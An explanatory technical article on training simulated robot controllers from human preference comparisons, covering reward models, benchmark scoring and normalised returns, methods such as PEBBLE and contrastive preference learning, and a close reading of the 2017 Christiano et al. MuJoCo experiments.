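# Learning robot control from human feedback: how close the trained policies come to the benchmark's own reward

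## What is being compared: human judgement, the default reward and the trained policy

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a robot controller without a written formula for good behaviour. A person watches pairs of short clips of the robot and picks the better one in each pair. A neural network called the reward model learns from those choices to score behaviour, and the controller then trains to get high scores.

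Most tests of the method run in simulation, on walking, running and reaching tasks that already have a formula for rewarding good behaviour. Researchers hide the formula while the controller learns from comparisons, then use it to score the result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) sets the target at reward "nearly as high" as direct training on the formula would give. Such a score is easy to misread, because the formula is only one version of the task and "nearly as high" depends on how good the directly trained controller was.

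### A simulated walker

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The robot in the Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* task is a flat two-legged figure with seven body parts and six hinges. Every 0.008 seconds of simulated time, the controller receives 17 numbers (the height and tilt of the torso, the joint angles, and the speeds of all the parts) and returns six torques, one for each hinge. The policy is the rule that turns the 17 numbers into the six torques, and it is usually a neural network.

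After each step the simulator computes a single number, the reward:

$$r = 1 + v - 0.001\,(a_1^2 + \dots + a_6^2)$$

Here $v$ is the forward speed in metres per second and the $a_i$ are the torques, each between −1 and 1. The walker earns the constant 1 for staying "healthy", which means keeping its torso between 0.8 and 2.0 metres high and tilted by no more than one radian. The episode ends if the walker falls, and otherwise runs for 1000 steps, or eight seconds.

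The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. A walker that stands still throughout gets about 1000, and one that moves at a steady 3 metres per second gets about 4000. The torque penalty subtracts at most 6 points per episode, so it hardly affects the total.

This formula is the default reward that ships with the task, but its weights are a choice. The Farama Foundation's *MO-Walker2D* scores forward speed and effort separately, and users can recover the original task by weighting them 1 and 0.001, respectively. A heavier weight on effort could favour a different gait.

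Training algorithms usually maximise a discounted return, which *PEBBLE* (2021) writes as $\sum_k \gamma^k r_{t+k}$ with $\gamma$ below 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps ahead counts about 37% as much as the same reward now. Benchmark scores are normally the undiscounted sum of rewards, so even training on the default reward does not optimise exactly the reported score.

### The benchmarks

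Walker2D belongs to a family of tasks dating back to *OpenAI Gym* (2016), a collection of environments that included 2D and 3D robots in the MuJoCo physics engine. *Gymnasium* (2024) describes the library that continues Gym.

*DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) describes similar robots with a uniform scoring scheme. Each step of a benchmark task gives a reward between 0 and 1, and an episode lasts 1000 steps, so returns range from 0 to 1000. The reward for Cheetah, a two-legged running robot, is its forward speed in metres per second divided by 10, up to a maximum of 1.

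Meta-World has 50 tasks for one simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or picking up and placing an object. Researchers usually report how often the arm succeeds rather than the return.

*D4RL* (2020) supplies recordings from which a policy has to learn without interacting with the environment. According to *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (2024), the recordings come from random, half-trained and fully trained policies, and from mixtures of these.

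### The task, the instructions, the labels and the formula

Papers often use "the task" to mean any of four things, which can differ: the behaviour someone has in mind, the written instructions raters receive, the labels they give, and the default reward.

The person's own idea of the task is the vaguest of the things being compared. Someone who wants a two-legged robot to walk probably expects the legs to alternate and would object to a dragging foot, but may never write that down. Christiano and colleagues' instructions for rating their walker don't mention gait. Raters first judge whether the joint where the three limbs meet moves to the right. If two clips are roughly equal on that, they choose the one in which the joint is higher.

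These instructions rank the criteria by priority, whereas the benchmark formula adds them together. For Ant, a four-legged robot, standing upright comes first and speed only breaks ties, so an upright ant that stands still ranks above a toppled one that slides quickly to the right. Under a sum of speed and an upright bonus, enough speed could reverse that ranking. Still, the instructions and the formulas mostly refer to the same quantities, and the gap is probably smaller here than for a task with no formula.

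Raters had to apply the instructions to clips of one or two seconds, and took three to five seconds per answer on average. They could also call a tie or answer "can't tell". Some answers are mistakes, and Christiano and colleagues allow for this in their reward model by assuming a 10% chance that a rater responds at random. The instructions also told raters to judge only what the clip shows, so a fast lunge beats a slower, stable stride even if the robot falls just after the clip ends.

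The default reward can include quantities that raters cannot see. Torques are not visible on video, so Christiano and colleagues removed the torque penalty from the Gym formulas. They also replaced the rule that ends an episode when the robot falls with a penalty, because an early ending reveals part of the goal. The "true reward" in their results is therefore an edited version of the benchmark's default reward.

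A default reward can also fail to capture what its designers intended. Tassa and colleagues warn that it is "surprisingly easy" to write tasks that a learning agent solves with a very different strategy from the one expected. Their humanoid can earn the running reward while moving backwards or sideways, which they accept because it helps exploration.

The reward formula can also change between versions of a benchmark. The Farama Foundation notes that before version 5, Walker2D gave the healthy bonus even on steps when the walker was unhealthy, and its two feet had different friction. Meta-World changed more drastically. In *Meta-World+*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) found that a new set of rewards had replaced the original set without documentation. In the pick-and-place task, success earns around 1200 per step under the old formula and 10 under the new one.

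Many experiments avoid these gaps by replacing people with a programmed labeller. It adds up the default reward over each clip and picks the clip with the larger sum, so the labels follow directly from the reward formula. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) explain in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference-based methods, that these labels are instant and that the formula behind them is available for scoring, whereas nobody has access to a human rater's reward function. A high score with a programmed labeller is evidence that the training method can recover a formula from comparisons, but not evidence about how people judge robots.

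### Near-optimal means near a reference policy

No one knows the best possible return on Walker2D. The Control Suite's limit of 1000 is an upper bound, and the formula does not guarantee that a simulated cheetah can run at 10 metres per second on every step. Tassa and colleagues checked their benchmark tasks by running several learning algorithms until at least one solved each task. They computed an exact optimum for one domain, a row of connected masses with a quadratic reward, which is not in the benchmarking set.

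Researchers therefore train a second policy, called the reference policy, directly on the default reward and use its return as the target. The quality of this policy depends on the algorithm, the settings and the length of training. Researchers most often use soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses past experience and needs comparatively few trials. D4RL's "medium" recordings came from a SAC policy whose training was stopped early, after a million steps, and its "expert" recordings came from a fully trained one. A policy that looks near-optimal compared with the partly trained SAC policy may look mediocre compared with the fully trained one.

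SAC can also fall short of the optimum after long training. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares it with a policy trained on artificial preferences, giving both ten million steps. The preference-trained policy matched or exceeded SAC on Walker2d, Hopper, Swimmer and Humanoid. Wherever it exceeded SAC, SAC had not reached the optimum. SAC's results also fluctuated during training, and the settings that reduced the fluctuations lowered its average return.

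SAC, the reference, fails on some tasks, and a policy that scores near it on those tasks fails too. On a task in which a simulated hand uses a hammer, *D4RL* reports a raw score of −248.7 for SAC and 16,140.8 for a policy that only imitates expert recordings.

The version of the reward also matters. McLean and colleagues trained the PaCo algorithm on the same ten Meta-World tasks with each version. Its success rate was 26.2% with the old rewards and 73.6% with the new ones.

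### How to read a normalised return

Raw returns are hard to compare across tasks, so Lee and colleagues divide one by the other:

$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{\text{return of the preference-trained policy}}{\text{return of the reference policy}}$$

Suppose a preference-trained policy earns 815 on a Control Suite task and the reference policy earns 931. The normalised return is 815/931, or 0.88.

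A robot that does nothing can still score above zero on this scale. In Walker2d, a walker that stands still collects a return of about 1000. *D4RL* lists a return of 4592.3 for SAC on the same task, so standing still gives a normalised return of 0.22.

D4RL's own score subtracts a random policy's return from both the trained policy's return and the expert's before dividing, then multiplies by 100, so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert 100. For HalfCheetah, *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives returns of −280.18 for the random policy and 12,135.0 for the expert. A return of 6000 therefore scores 50.6, compared with a plain ratio of 0.49. The two measures nearly agree here because the random policy's return is close to zero relative to the expert's. They differ more on tasks where a random policy already collects a good part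 of the reward.

The timing of the measurement makes a larger difference. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) computes the ratio throughout training and averages the results. The invented figures below again end at 815 and 931.

| Point in training | Preference-trained policy | Reference policy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
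| 1 | 100 | 400 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 400 | 800 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 700 | 931 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 800 | 931 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 815 | 931 | 0.88 |

The final ratio is 0.88, but the average is 0.65 because it also reflects how quickly the policy learned. Metcalf and colleagues report an average of 0.74 for the PEBBLE algorithm on the Control Suite's walking task, with 500 labels from a programmed labeller. The finished policy may well have been closer to SAC than that. They also report 1.10 for an improved method on a four-legged walking task, but a policy that learns sooner than the reference can average above 1 without ending up any better.

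A ratio also doesn't show how good the reference was. In *STAR*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues divide their method's scores by SAC's and get 0.881 on three Control Suite tasks and 1.000 on three Meta-World tasks. The second figure means that the method matched SAC on average, but the arm can still fail often. In another table in the paper, the arm's success rate is 65.0% at opening a window and 81.2% at sweeping an object into a hole.

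### Three questions about a trained policy

A normalised return measures how well the policy scores on the default reward. It does not measure whether the policy does what people wanted, or whether the learned reward ranks behaviour correctly, including in situations the policy never encountered.

Christiano and colleagues already measured a robot's score separately from people's satisfaction with its behaviour. They added up the reward when a task had a formula for it. Otherwise, they stated a goal in ordinary language, had a person judge how well the robot fulfilled it, and published the videos.

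Lee and colleagues checked the learned reward directly by plotting the reward model's output beside the default reward while a trained policy was running. They found the two "reasonably well-aligned". This is encouraging, but it covers only the behaviour that the trained policy produces.

A backflip shows how the answers can differ. Christiano and colleagues taught Hopper, a one-legged robot, to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which they made themselves in under an hour. The robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat, so it did what its trainers wanted. Gym's formula for Hopper rewards moving forward while staying upright, so a robot that keeps flipping on the spot would score badly. It is harder to tell whether the reward model was right, because there is no formula for a backflip to compare it with. The model may have learned what makes a good backflip, or only some feature that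 accompanied backflips in the clips the trainers compared.

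## How a policy is trained from comparisons alone

The benchmark walkers and the backflipping Hopper came out of the same training loop. Christiano and colleagues run its parts side by side, but one round is easiest to follow in order:

1. The policy controls the simulated robot, and a program records what the robot senses and does.
2. The program cuts the recordings into short clips, called segments, and chooses pairs of them.
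3. A labeller picks the better segment in each pair, calls a tie or declines to compare them.
4. The reward model trains on all the preference labels so far.
5. The reward model gives every new step of behaviour a number, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn larger sums of these numbers.

The adjusted policy behaves differently, which provides new segments for the next round of comparisons. People judge less than 1% of what the robot does, and the reward model scores the rest.

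### From choices to rewards

A label covers a whole segment, but training the policy requires a reward at every step. The reward model $\hat r$ therefore takes the observation $o_t$ and action $a_t$ from a single step and returns a predicted reward. Adding up these predictions over a segment gives the segment's score. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, call the sum of rewards in a segment its partial return.

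The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for scoring things by paired comparisons, turns two such sums into the probability that the labeller prefers segment 1 to segment 2:

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^1, a_t^1)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^1, a_t^1) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o_t^2, a_t^2)}$$

If the sums are 2.0 and 1.0, the probability is $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or 0.73. Sums of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, because only the difference counts. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings similarly gives the chance that one beats the other.

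Training then reduces the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the reward model gave a low probability to the answer that the labeller chose:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \big( y \log p + (1-y) \log (1-p) \big)$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability that the labeller prefers segment 1. The label $y$ is 1 if the labeller chose segment 1, 0 for segment 2 and 0.5 for a tie. Training excludes pairs that the labeller declines to compare. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller picks the segment with the higher sum and 1.31 otherwise. For a tie, the loss is smallest when the two sums are equal.

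One comparison contains no information about which moment in a segment mattered. The gradient of the loss pushes the reward of every step in the preferred segment up by the same amount (0.27 in the example, or 1 − 0.73) and the reward of every step in the other segment down by that amount. Separating good steps from bad ones therefore requires many comparisons in which similar steps recur. If stumbles keep appearing in rejected segments while steady strides appear in both kinds, the stumbles end up with lower rewards.

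Christiano and colleagues assume that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the probability a little, to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05, or about 0.71. This assumption matters more when the sums are far apart. If they differ by 10 and the rater presses the wrong key, the loss is about 10 under the plain formula and about 3 under the adjusted one, so a single mistake distorts the reward model much less.

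### The labels do not fix the level of the reward

Adding 5 to the reward of every step raises the sum of each 50-step segment by 250. The difference between two segments' sums stays the same, and so does every predicted probability. The labels therefore fit the original and shifted reward models equally well.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) states that adding a constant to every reward does not change which policies are best when all possible trajectories from each state are equally long. It can change them if the robot's behaviour affects when the episode ends. For example, a walker might either walk for 1000 steps or fall after 100, which ends the episode. At a learned reward of 0.5 per step, walking earns 500 and falling earns 50. If every reward is reduced by 1, walking earns −500 and falling earns −50, so falling becomes the better policy.

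Christiano and colleagues normalise the learned reward to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The zero mean is a convention, and the fixed standard deviation keeps the size of the rewards steady each time the reward model changes. In tasks where episodes can end early, the choice of mean affects how the policy behaves. This problem did not arise in their tasks because they had removed early endings. *Parenting* (2019), which proposes learning a policy directly from human input, notes that researchers can tune the mean by experiment, but must do so separately for each problem.

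### Ensembles, queries and the timing of labels

A neural network can easily overfit a few hundred labels. Christiano and colleagues train three reward models, each on its own random resample of the labels, and average their normalised outputs. They also hold back about 37% of the labels from each model to test for overfitting. If the loss on these labels rises too far above the training loss, they strengthen a penalty on large network weights.

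The three models also help choose which pairs to show. The program draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs, and each model predicts the labeller's choice for each pair. An answer will help resolve the models' disagreement if they predict 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for the same pair, but will probably add little if they all predict about 0.9. The program therefore sends the labeller the pairs on which the models disagree most.

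It's less clear that choosing segments by disagreement helps. Christiano and colleagues found that it made performance worse on some tasks. Lee and colleagues found that it beat random selection on a four-legged walking task, even though the labeller called more ties. *PEBBLE* reports no extra gain on the simpler Walker and Cheetah tasks. One possible reason is that the selected segments often show behaviour the current policy rarely produces, so the answers do little for what it is learning now. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives this explanation and proposes choosing segments from the policy's recent behaviour instead.

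The timing of labels matters for a similar reason. A policy that has learned to walk reaches states it never reached early in training, so a reward model fitted only to early behaviour has to extrapolate. Christiano and colleagues found that labels collected only at the start of training captured just part of the true reward, and that maximising this part could produce bizarre behaviour. They therefore collected a quarter of the comparisons from an untrained policy and the rest during training, at a rate that fell to half its initial value after two million steps and to a quarter after six million.

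The exact labeling schedule seems to matter less. Lee and colleagues compared steady, falling and rising rates of labeling with the same total number of labels, and saw no big gain from varying the rate in most environments.

Refitting the reward model, however, keeps changing the rewards the policy is trained to maximise. Christiano and colleagues handled this with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an algorithm that learns only from the current policy's behaviour and then discards that data. This prevents old rewards from mixing with new ones, but the robot needs a great deal of practice.

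### PEBBLE

PEBBLE trains the policy with SAC, which stores past steps in a replay buffer. A stored step that earned 0.4 from an earlier reward model might earn −0.2 from the current one. PEBBLE recomputes the reward of every stored step whenever the reward model changes, so that SAC doesn't train on a mixture of old and new rewards.

It also delays the first question. An untrained robot mostly twitches, and a choice between two twitching robots is hard to make and not very informative. The policy first spends 10,000 steps exploring, with no labels at all, for the reward

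$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^k \rVert$$

where $s_t$ is the robot's current state and $s_t^k$ is its $k$-th nearest neighbour in the replay buffer. The reward is high when the robot gets into a state unlike those it has already visited. Labelling starts once the buffer holds this more varied behaviour, and since PEBBLE relabels the exploration steps too, they become training data for the real task.

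After that, training follows the usual loop. On the Control Suite's walking task with a budget of 1400 labels, the program requests 140 comparisons every 20,000 steps, each between two 50-step segments. It usually picks pairs for which the predicted probability that one segment is preferred over the other is close to 0.5. It uses three reward models together for scoring, and limiting each model's output to between −1 and 1 makes their training more stable.

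PEBBLE needs a simulator and a labeller who is available throughout training. It produces a policy, a reward model and a buffer of scored experience. In the *PEBBLE* experiments, relabelling significantly improved performance on the four-legged walking task, and exploration improved it further.

PEBBLE often did poorly when Lee and colleagues tested it with programmed labellers that flipped 10% of their answers or chose with some randomness. Label smoothing, a common remedy for wrong labels, did not help. The number of labels needed can also be impractical. Two of the robot-arm tasks, sweeping an object into a hole and opening a drawer, had budgets of up to 50,000 labels, which would take a person between 42 and 69 hours at three to five seconds per answer.

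### Training from a fixed dataset

When only recordings are available, as in D4RL, researchers cut segments from them, collect labels on some pairs and fit a reward model in the usual way. The model then scores every recorded step, and an offline reinforcement learning algorithm, most commonly implicit Q-learning (IQL), trains a policy on the scored recordings. Offline algorithms keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, because a policy that strays far from it reaches situations the recordings don't cover.

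The output is again a policy and a reward model, but nobody can correct the reward model with labels on what the new policy does. In *Inverse Preference Learning*, Hejna and Sadigh (2023) describe how errors in the reward model pass to the Q-function and then to the policy. The Q-function estimates the return from taking a given action in a given state and following the policy afterwards.

How the reward model is fitted makes a large difference. It underfits with too few updates and overfits with too many, and finding the right number usually requires spare labels. On one set of Hopper recordings, Hejna and Sadigh's version of this standard method scored 70.2 on D4RL's scale, compared with 11.6 for an earlier implementation. They attribute the improvement to careful tuning and to training on random sub-sections of the segments. Both results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations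 of 35 and 30, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### Doing without a step-level reward model

If errors build up from one network to the next, one remedy is to have fewer networks. Inverse preference learning removes the reward model and trains the Q-function on the labels directly. It relies on the Bellman equation, which says that the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. Hejna and Sadigh rearrange the equation to give the reward:

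$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\,[V(s')]$$

Here $V(s')$ is the return expected from the next state $s'$. If $Q$ is 10.0, $V(s')$ is 9.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the implied reward is about 0.6. This implied reward replaces $\hat r$ in the Bradley-Terry formula. Training alternates between fitting $Q$ to the labels and updating $V$. The policy then imitates the recorded actions, with more weight on actions whose $Q$ is high relative to $V$.

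Training uses the same recordings and labels as before and produces a Q-function and a policy. The formula above gives the reward if it is needed.

The labels don't determine the reward's overall level, which becomes a serious problem here. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward leaves the fit to the labels unchanged but raises $Q$ by $c/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100c$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. The values can keep climbing indefinitely. Hejna and Sadigh add a penalty on the squared implied rewards to keep them near zero. When they removed it, the score on the Hopper recordings fell from 73.6 to 10.4. Even with the penalty, training can be unstable because the implied reward and the policy change together, and scores often peaked before training ended.

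Contrastive preference learning, from Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, removes the Q-function as well. It assumes that people prefer the segment whose decisions fall less far short of optimal ones, rather than the one with more reward. How far an action falls short is its optimal advantage, $A^*$. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for keeping its actions somewhat random, the optimal advantage has a simple link to the optimal policy $\pi^*$:

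$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

The temperature $\alpha$ sets the weight given to randomness. A segment's score is therefore the discounted sum of $\alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ over its steps, so the labels train the policy directly. Suppose the log-probabilities of the recorded actions add up to −40 in the first segment and −50 in the second. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and no discounting, the scores are −4 and −5, and the predicted preference for the first segment is again 0.73. If the labeller preferred the first segment, training makes its actions more likely relative to those in the second.

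The method takes a set of labelled segments, including the robot's actions, and produces a policy without a separate reward model that could be inspected or used to train another policy. The level problem disappears because the probabilities of all the actions in a state must add up to one. Training is also faster. From camera images, it took 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 hours for a method that uses a reward model and IQL.

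But when labels are limited, many policies fit them equally well, and some favour actions that never appear in the data. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues counter this by multiplying the rejected segment's score by a number below 1. With a factor of 0.5, raising both scores in the example by one point cuts the loss from 1.70 to 1.31; without the factor, the loss would not change. Training therefore pushes the policy to make all recorded actions more likely.

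The method also depends on its assumption about how people choose. On one set of Walker recordings with human labels, it scored 48.3, compared with 71.6 for the method with a reward model and IQL. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the labels caused the lower score, because a single person had produced them by following rules set in advance.

Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, return to the problem that a label does not show which step mattered. A five-step segment with a total of 5 could have 1 at every step, or 5 at the first step and 0 at the rest, and the labels fit both equally well. Other methods fit totals and then use the individual values to train the policy. PAWS learns an advantage function from the labels with the Bradley-Terry formula, but only ever uses its total over a segment, $A(\tau)$. The policy imitates all the recorded actions, and every action in a segment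 gets the same weight:

$$w(\tau) = \exp\!\big(A(\tau)/\eta\big)$$

With $\eta = 1$, a segment totaling 2.0 counts 2.7 times as much as one totaling 1.0. A small $\eta$ concentrates training on a few segments, while a large $\eta$ makes PAWS close to plain imitation. Taranovic and colleagues set $\eta$ so that the effective number of segments is 10% of the dataset for arm tasks and 30% for walking and running.

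The researchers tested the idea by training policies on the same kind of advantage function, using either segment totals or single-step values. Over ten Meta-World tasks with 500 labels, the arm succeeded 78% of the time with totals and 63% or 67% with single-step values, depending on the network. In another test, they trained the advantage function once on 64-step segments and shortened only the segments used to train the policy. Success fell from 78.2% with 64-step segments to 64.3% with 8-step segments. This is good evidence that single-step values limited the policies' success in these experiments.

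However, the data suited the method. The recordings came from four policies of different skill, so a segment tended to be good or bad throughout. Taranovic and colleagues expect single-step weights to do better when good and bad actions mix within a segment. Because PAWS learns by imitation, it can learn little from recordings that contain no good behaviour.

Their comparison also shows how the other direct methods perform with few labels. A program labelled the pairs according to how likely an expert policy was to take the recorded actions.

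| Method | Success with 50 labels | Success with 500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation, no labels used | 46.2% | 57.3% |
| Inverse preference learning | 45.7% | 59.8% |
| Contrastive preference learning | 42.9% | 67.6% |
| Preference Transformer (reward model, then IQL) | 50.1% | 73.5% |
| PAWS (simpler network) | 50.8% | 78.3% |

With 50 labels, inverse and contrastive preference learning did no better than imitating everything in the dataset. The Preference Transformer, which keeps a separate reward model, beat both methods at either label budget, so removing the reward model does not in itself improve results.

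Taranovic and colleagues also ran a test with ten volunteers, who each compared 50 pairs for two of the arm tasks. Each training run used one person's answers. PAWS opened the door in 86.0% of attempts, against 76.9% for the Preference Transformer. On the button-pressing task, the two methods were within two percentage points of each other, which is less than the margin of error.

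## The 2017 MuJoCo experiment: human labels against the true reward

The claim that human comparisons can nearly replace a reward formula comes from Christiano and colleagues' experiments on eight OpenAI Gym tasks. Hopper, Walker, Cheetah and Ant must walk or run, Swimmer must swim, and Reacher is an arm that must keep its tip near a dot. Pendulum and Double-pendulum are balancing tasks. The researchers included Pendulum because it is about as hard as the tasks in earlier work on learning from preferences.

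For each task, they trained policies from:

- 700 comparisons by a person
- 350, 700 or 1400 comparisons by a programmed labeller
- the reward formula itself, with no comparisons (the reference policy)

All the policies learned with TRPO, so the main difference between them was where the reward came from. The reward model had two layers of 64 units. Clips lasted 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 steps depending on the task. At three to five seconds per answer, 700 comparisons take a person 35 to 58 minutes.

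The programmed labeller helps explain a low score. If its labels also produce poor policies, either the comparisons contain too little information or the training isn't working. If only the person's labels produce poor policies, the person's answers are probably the problem.

### Scores under the formula

With 700 labels, Christiano and colleagues report that they "nearly match" training on the true reward in all eight tasks. Average performance was comparable, but training on a learned reward was less stable and had higher variance. They present the results as learning curves and don't define "nearly", so there is no normalised return to compare with figures from later papers.

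Human labels ranged from half as efficient as programmed ones to equally efficient, depending on the task, so 700 human labels were worth between 350 and 700 programmed ones. The exception was Ant, where human labels did significantly better than programmed ones.

Atari games were harder. With 5500 human labels per game, the policy never got past the first level of Qbert. In the driving game Enduro, however, it beat a policy trained on the true reward, because raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

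Policies trained on 1400 programmed labels scored slightly higher than the reference policies, which is the oddest result. The programmed labels come only from the reward formula, so they contain no information that the formula lacks. If the difference is real, the reference policies must have fallen short of the best possible score under that formula.

Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was "slightly better shaped" because it gives positive rewards to behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward. For example, a hopper has to crouch before it jumps. The formula rewards the forward movement that follows, but a learned reward might already be positive during the crouch.

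One conference reviewer of Christiano and colleagues' paper found this explanation unsatisfying and asked for a more rigorous analysis. Another asked how closely the learned reward matches the true one, which the learning curves cannot show.

Rahtz's *learning from human preferences*, an independent reproduction of the method, offers some informal support for the shaping explanation. In the game Pong, the predicted rewards seemed to include a small positive reward whenever the paddle hit the ball, even though the programmed labels came from the game's own reward.

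But Christiano and colleagues also gave the policies trained on a learned reward an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied. They adjusted this setting because a changing reward calls for more exploration. The extra exploration could account for part of their advantage over the reference policies, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

### The human results rest on single runs

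Each human curve comes from one training run, while the other curves average five. Since runs on a learned reward vary a lot, one lucky or unlucky run could make human labels look much better or worse than they are. This variation may partly explain the range from "half as efficient" to "equally efficient", as well as the result on Ant.

One of the researchers labelled Reacher and Cheetah because time was short, and contractors who knew neither the environments nor the algorithm labelled the other six tasks. On Hopper, one contractor departed from the usual labelling schedule, which Christiano and colleagues blame for the policy's irregular progress.

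The main finding is still plausible despite these problems, because policies learned to run on several robots, which is unlikely to happen by luck. Having only single runs is a bigger problem for the finer claims about how many programmed labels a human label is worth.

### The instructions paraphrased the formula

The contractors received a short description of each task that left little room for their own ideas of good movement. For Hopper and Walker, the first priority was "for the center of the robot to move to the right", and height was the tiebreaker. The instructions said that moving left was worse than not moving at all.

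According to Gym's documentation, Hopper's default reward has the same three parts as Walker2D's. Moving left makes the speed term negative, as the instructions imply. The formula has no separate term for height, but a hopper that falls over no longer counts as healthy, so the height tiebreaker roughly takes the place of the healthy bonus.

The match is even closer for Cheetah. Raters were told to prefer the robot that moved to the right as fast as possible, and apart from its torque penalty, the reward formula measures only forward speed.

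The Reacher instructions also told raters to rank an arm that is near the dot for a while and then far away below one that stays at an intermediate distance throughout. Suppose one arm spends half the clip at distance 0 and half at distance 2, while another stays at distance 1. Both average a distance of 1, so a penalty on distance would produce a tie. A penalty on squared distance averages 2 for the first arm and 1 for the second, which gives the ranking in the instructions. Raters for Double-pendulum received a similar rule.

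The experiment tests whether people can convey a formula by comparing clips, after being told most of it in words. Doing so is an achievement, because the reward model received neither the instructions nor the formula and had to infer the reward from people's answers. The experiment provides much less evidence about whether people who simply want a robot to walk well would prefer the clips that the formula scores higher.

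### On Ant, the wording may have mattered more than the raters

The instructions differ most from the formula on the Ant task, where "the first priority is for the robot to be standing upright", whatever its speed. Christiano and colleagues think the human labels were better because this preference was useful reward shaping. The formula also had a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less.

The ant's early behaviour makes this explanation plausible. Cao, Wong and Lin (2020) observed in *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* that their ant always flipped over at the start of training. Human labels that always rank the upright ant higher would teach the robot to stand first, which would make walking much easier to learn, whereas a programmed labeller can rank a fast slide higher.

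If so, whoever wrote the instructions deserves most of the credit. A simple test would be to program a labeller with the same priorities, upright first and speed second. If it matched the contractors, the advantage would come from the ranking rule, not from anything only people can see. Christiano and colleagues did not run this comparison, and the human result on Ant comes from a single run.

### The yardstick was an edited reward

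The removal of the torque penalty and of early endings, described earlier, affects what a high score means.

Removing the torque penalty hardly changes Hopper's score, because the penalty subtracts at most 3 points per episode and Gymnasium's *Hopper* page lists a reward threshold of 3800.

The edit still removes a known difference between how raters judge policies and how the formula scores them. A jerky policy and a smooth one can look much the same in a short video while using very different torques. The smooth one scores higher under the original formula but can tie with the jerky one under the edited formula. The experiment therefore cannot show how much worse the results get when raters miss something that the formula measures.

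The change to falls is larger. A robot that falls no longer loses all the reward it could have earned afterwards. It receives only a penalty, which the policy has to learn from comparisons, like the rest of the reward.

Editing the tasks made the test harder and more valid. The comparison with the reference policy is still fair as long as both use the edited task. But the returns are not comparable with published scores on the standard Gym tasks, and a policy that "nearly matches the true reward" would not necessarily come close to a good score on the default reward.

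### What happened when parts of the method were missing

Christiano and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed one at a time, using 700 programmed labels and averaging the results of five runs. Three of these tests are relevant to how far the learned reward can be trusted.

Policies did poorly when all the labels came from the start of training. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but didn't learn to score, and kept up very long rallies. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) explain in *Learning through human feedback* that the reward model can overrate situations it has no feedback on, and that the policy then learns to seek out those situations.

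The good scores came from training with a reward model that was corrected throughout, as the policy found new behaviour. They are evidence that the learned reward was good enough to guide that policy at each stage. A frozen copy of the same reward model might still overrate behaviour that this policy never tried.

Another test replaced the clips with single frames. Christiano and colleagues would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results this way, even though a label that applies to exactly one step should in one respect make learning easier. Longer clips helped more per comparison but less per frame. Human raters needed some time to understand even a very short clip, so shortening it further saved little effort. The researchers chose the shortest clip length at which answering time grew in proportion to length.

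In a third test, the reward model trained on the exact total reward of each clip instead of on comparisons. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, even though an exact total contains more information than a choice between two clips. Christiano and colleagues think this is because the rewards vary so much in size, which makes exact totals hard to fit. With comparisons, the reward model only has to get the differences roughly right.

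The test without an ensemble is harder to interpret because it changes two things at once. With only one reward model, there is no disagreement between models to guide the choice of clips, so the researchers also had to choose them at random. Rahtz managed with one reward model and random clips in Pong and Enduro, so the ensemble was not essential in at least those games. Early experiments also suggested that random selection was more likely to succeed.

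### The backflip

Scores under a reward formula show whether the method works, but it is meant to teach behaviour that has no formula. The best-known example is the backflipping Hopper, which needed 900 comparisons and, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), about 70 hours of simulated practice, though the simulation ran much faster than real time. Christiano and colleagues also taught Cheetah to move forward on one leg, with 800 comparisons in under an hour.

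For comparison, OpenAI spent two hours writing a reward formula for backflips. In simplified notation, it is

$$r = \omega\,(1 + 0.3\,h + 0.1\,p + 0.05\,b)$$

where $\omega$ is how fast the torso rotates backwards, $h$ is its height, $p$ is the sum of each motor's action times the speed of its joint, and $b$ is the robot's backward speed. Rotation matters most. At a height of 1.2 metres, for example, the height term adds 0.36 to the bracket, so the same rotation earns more in the air than near the ground. Nothing in the formula pays directly for landing upright.

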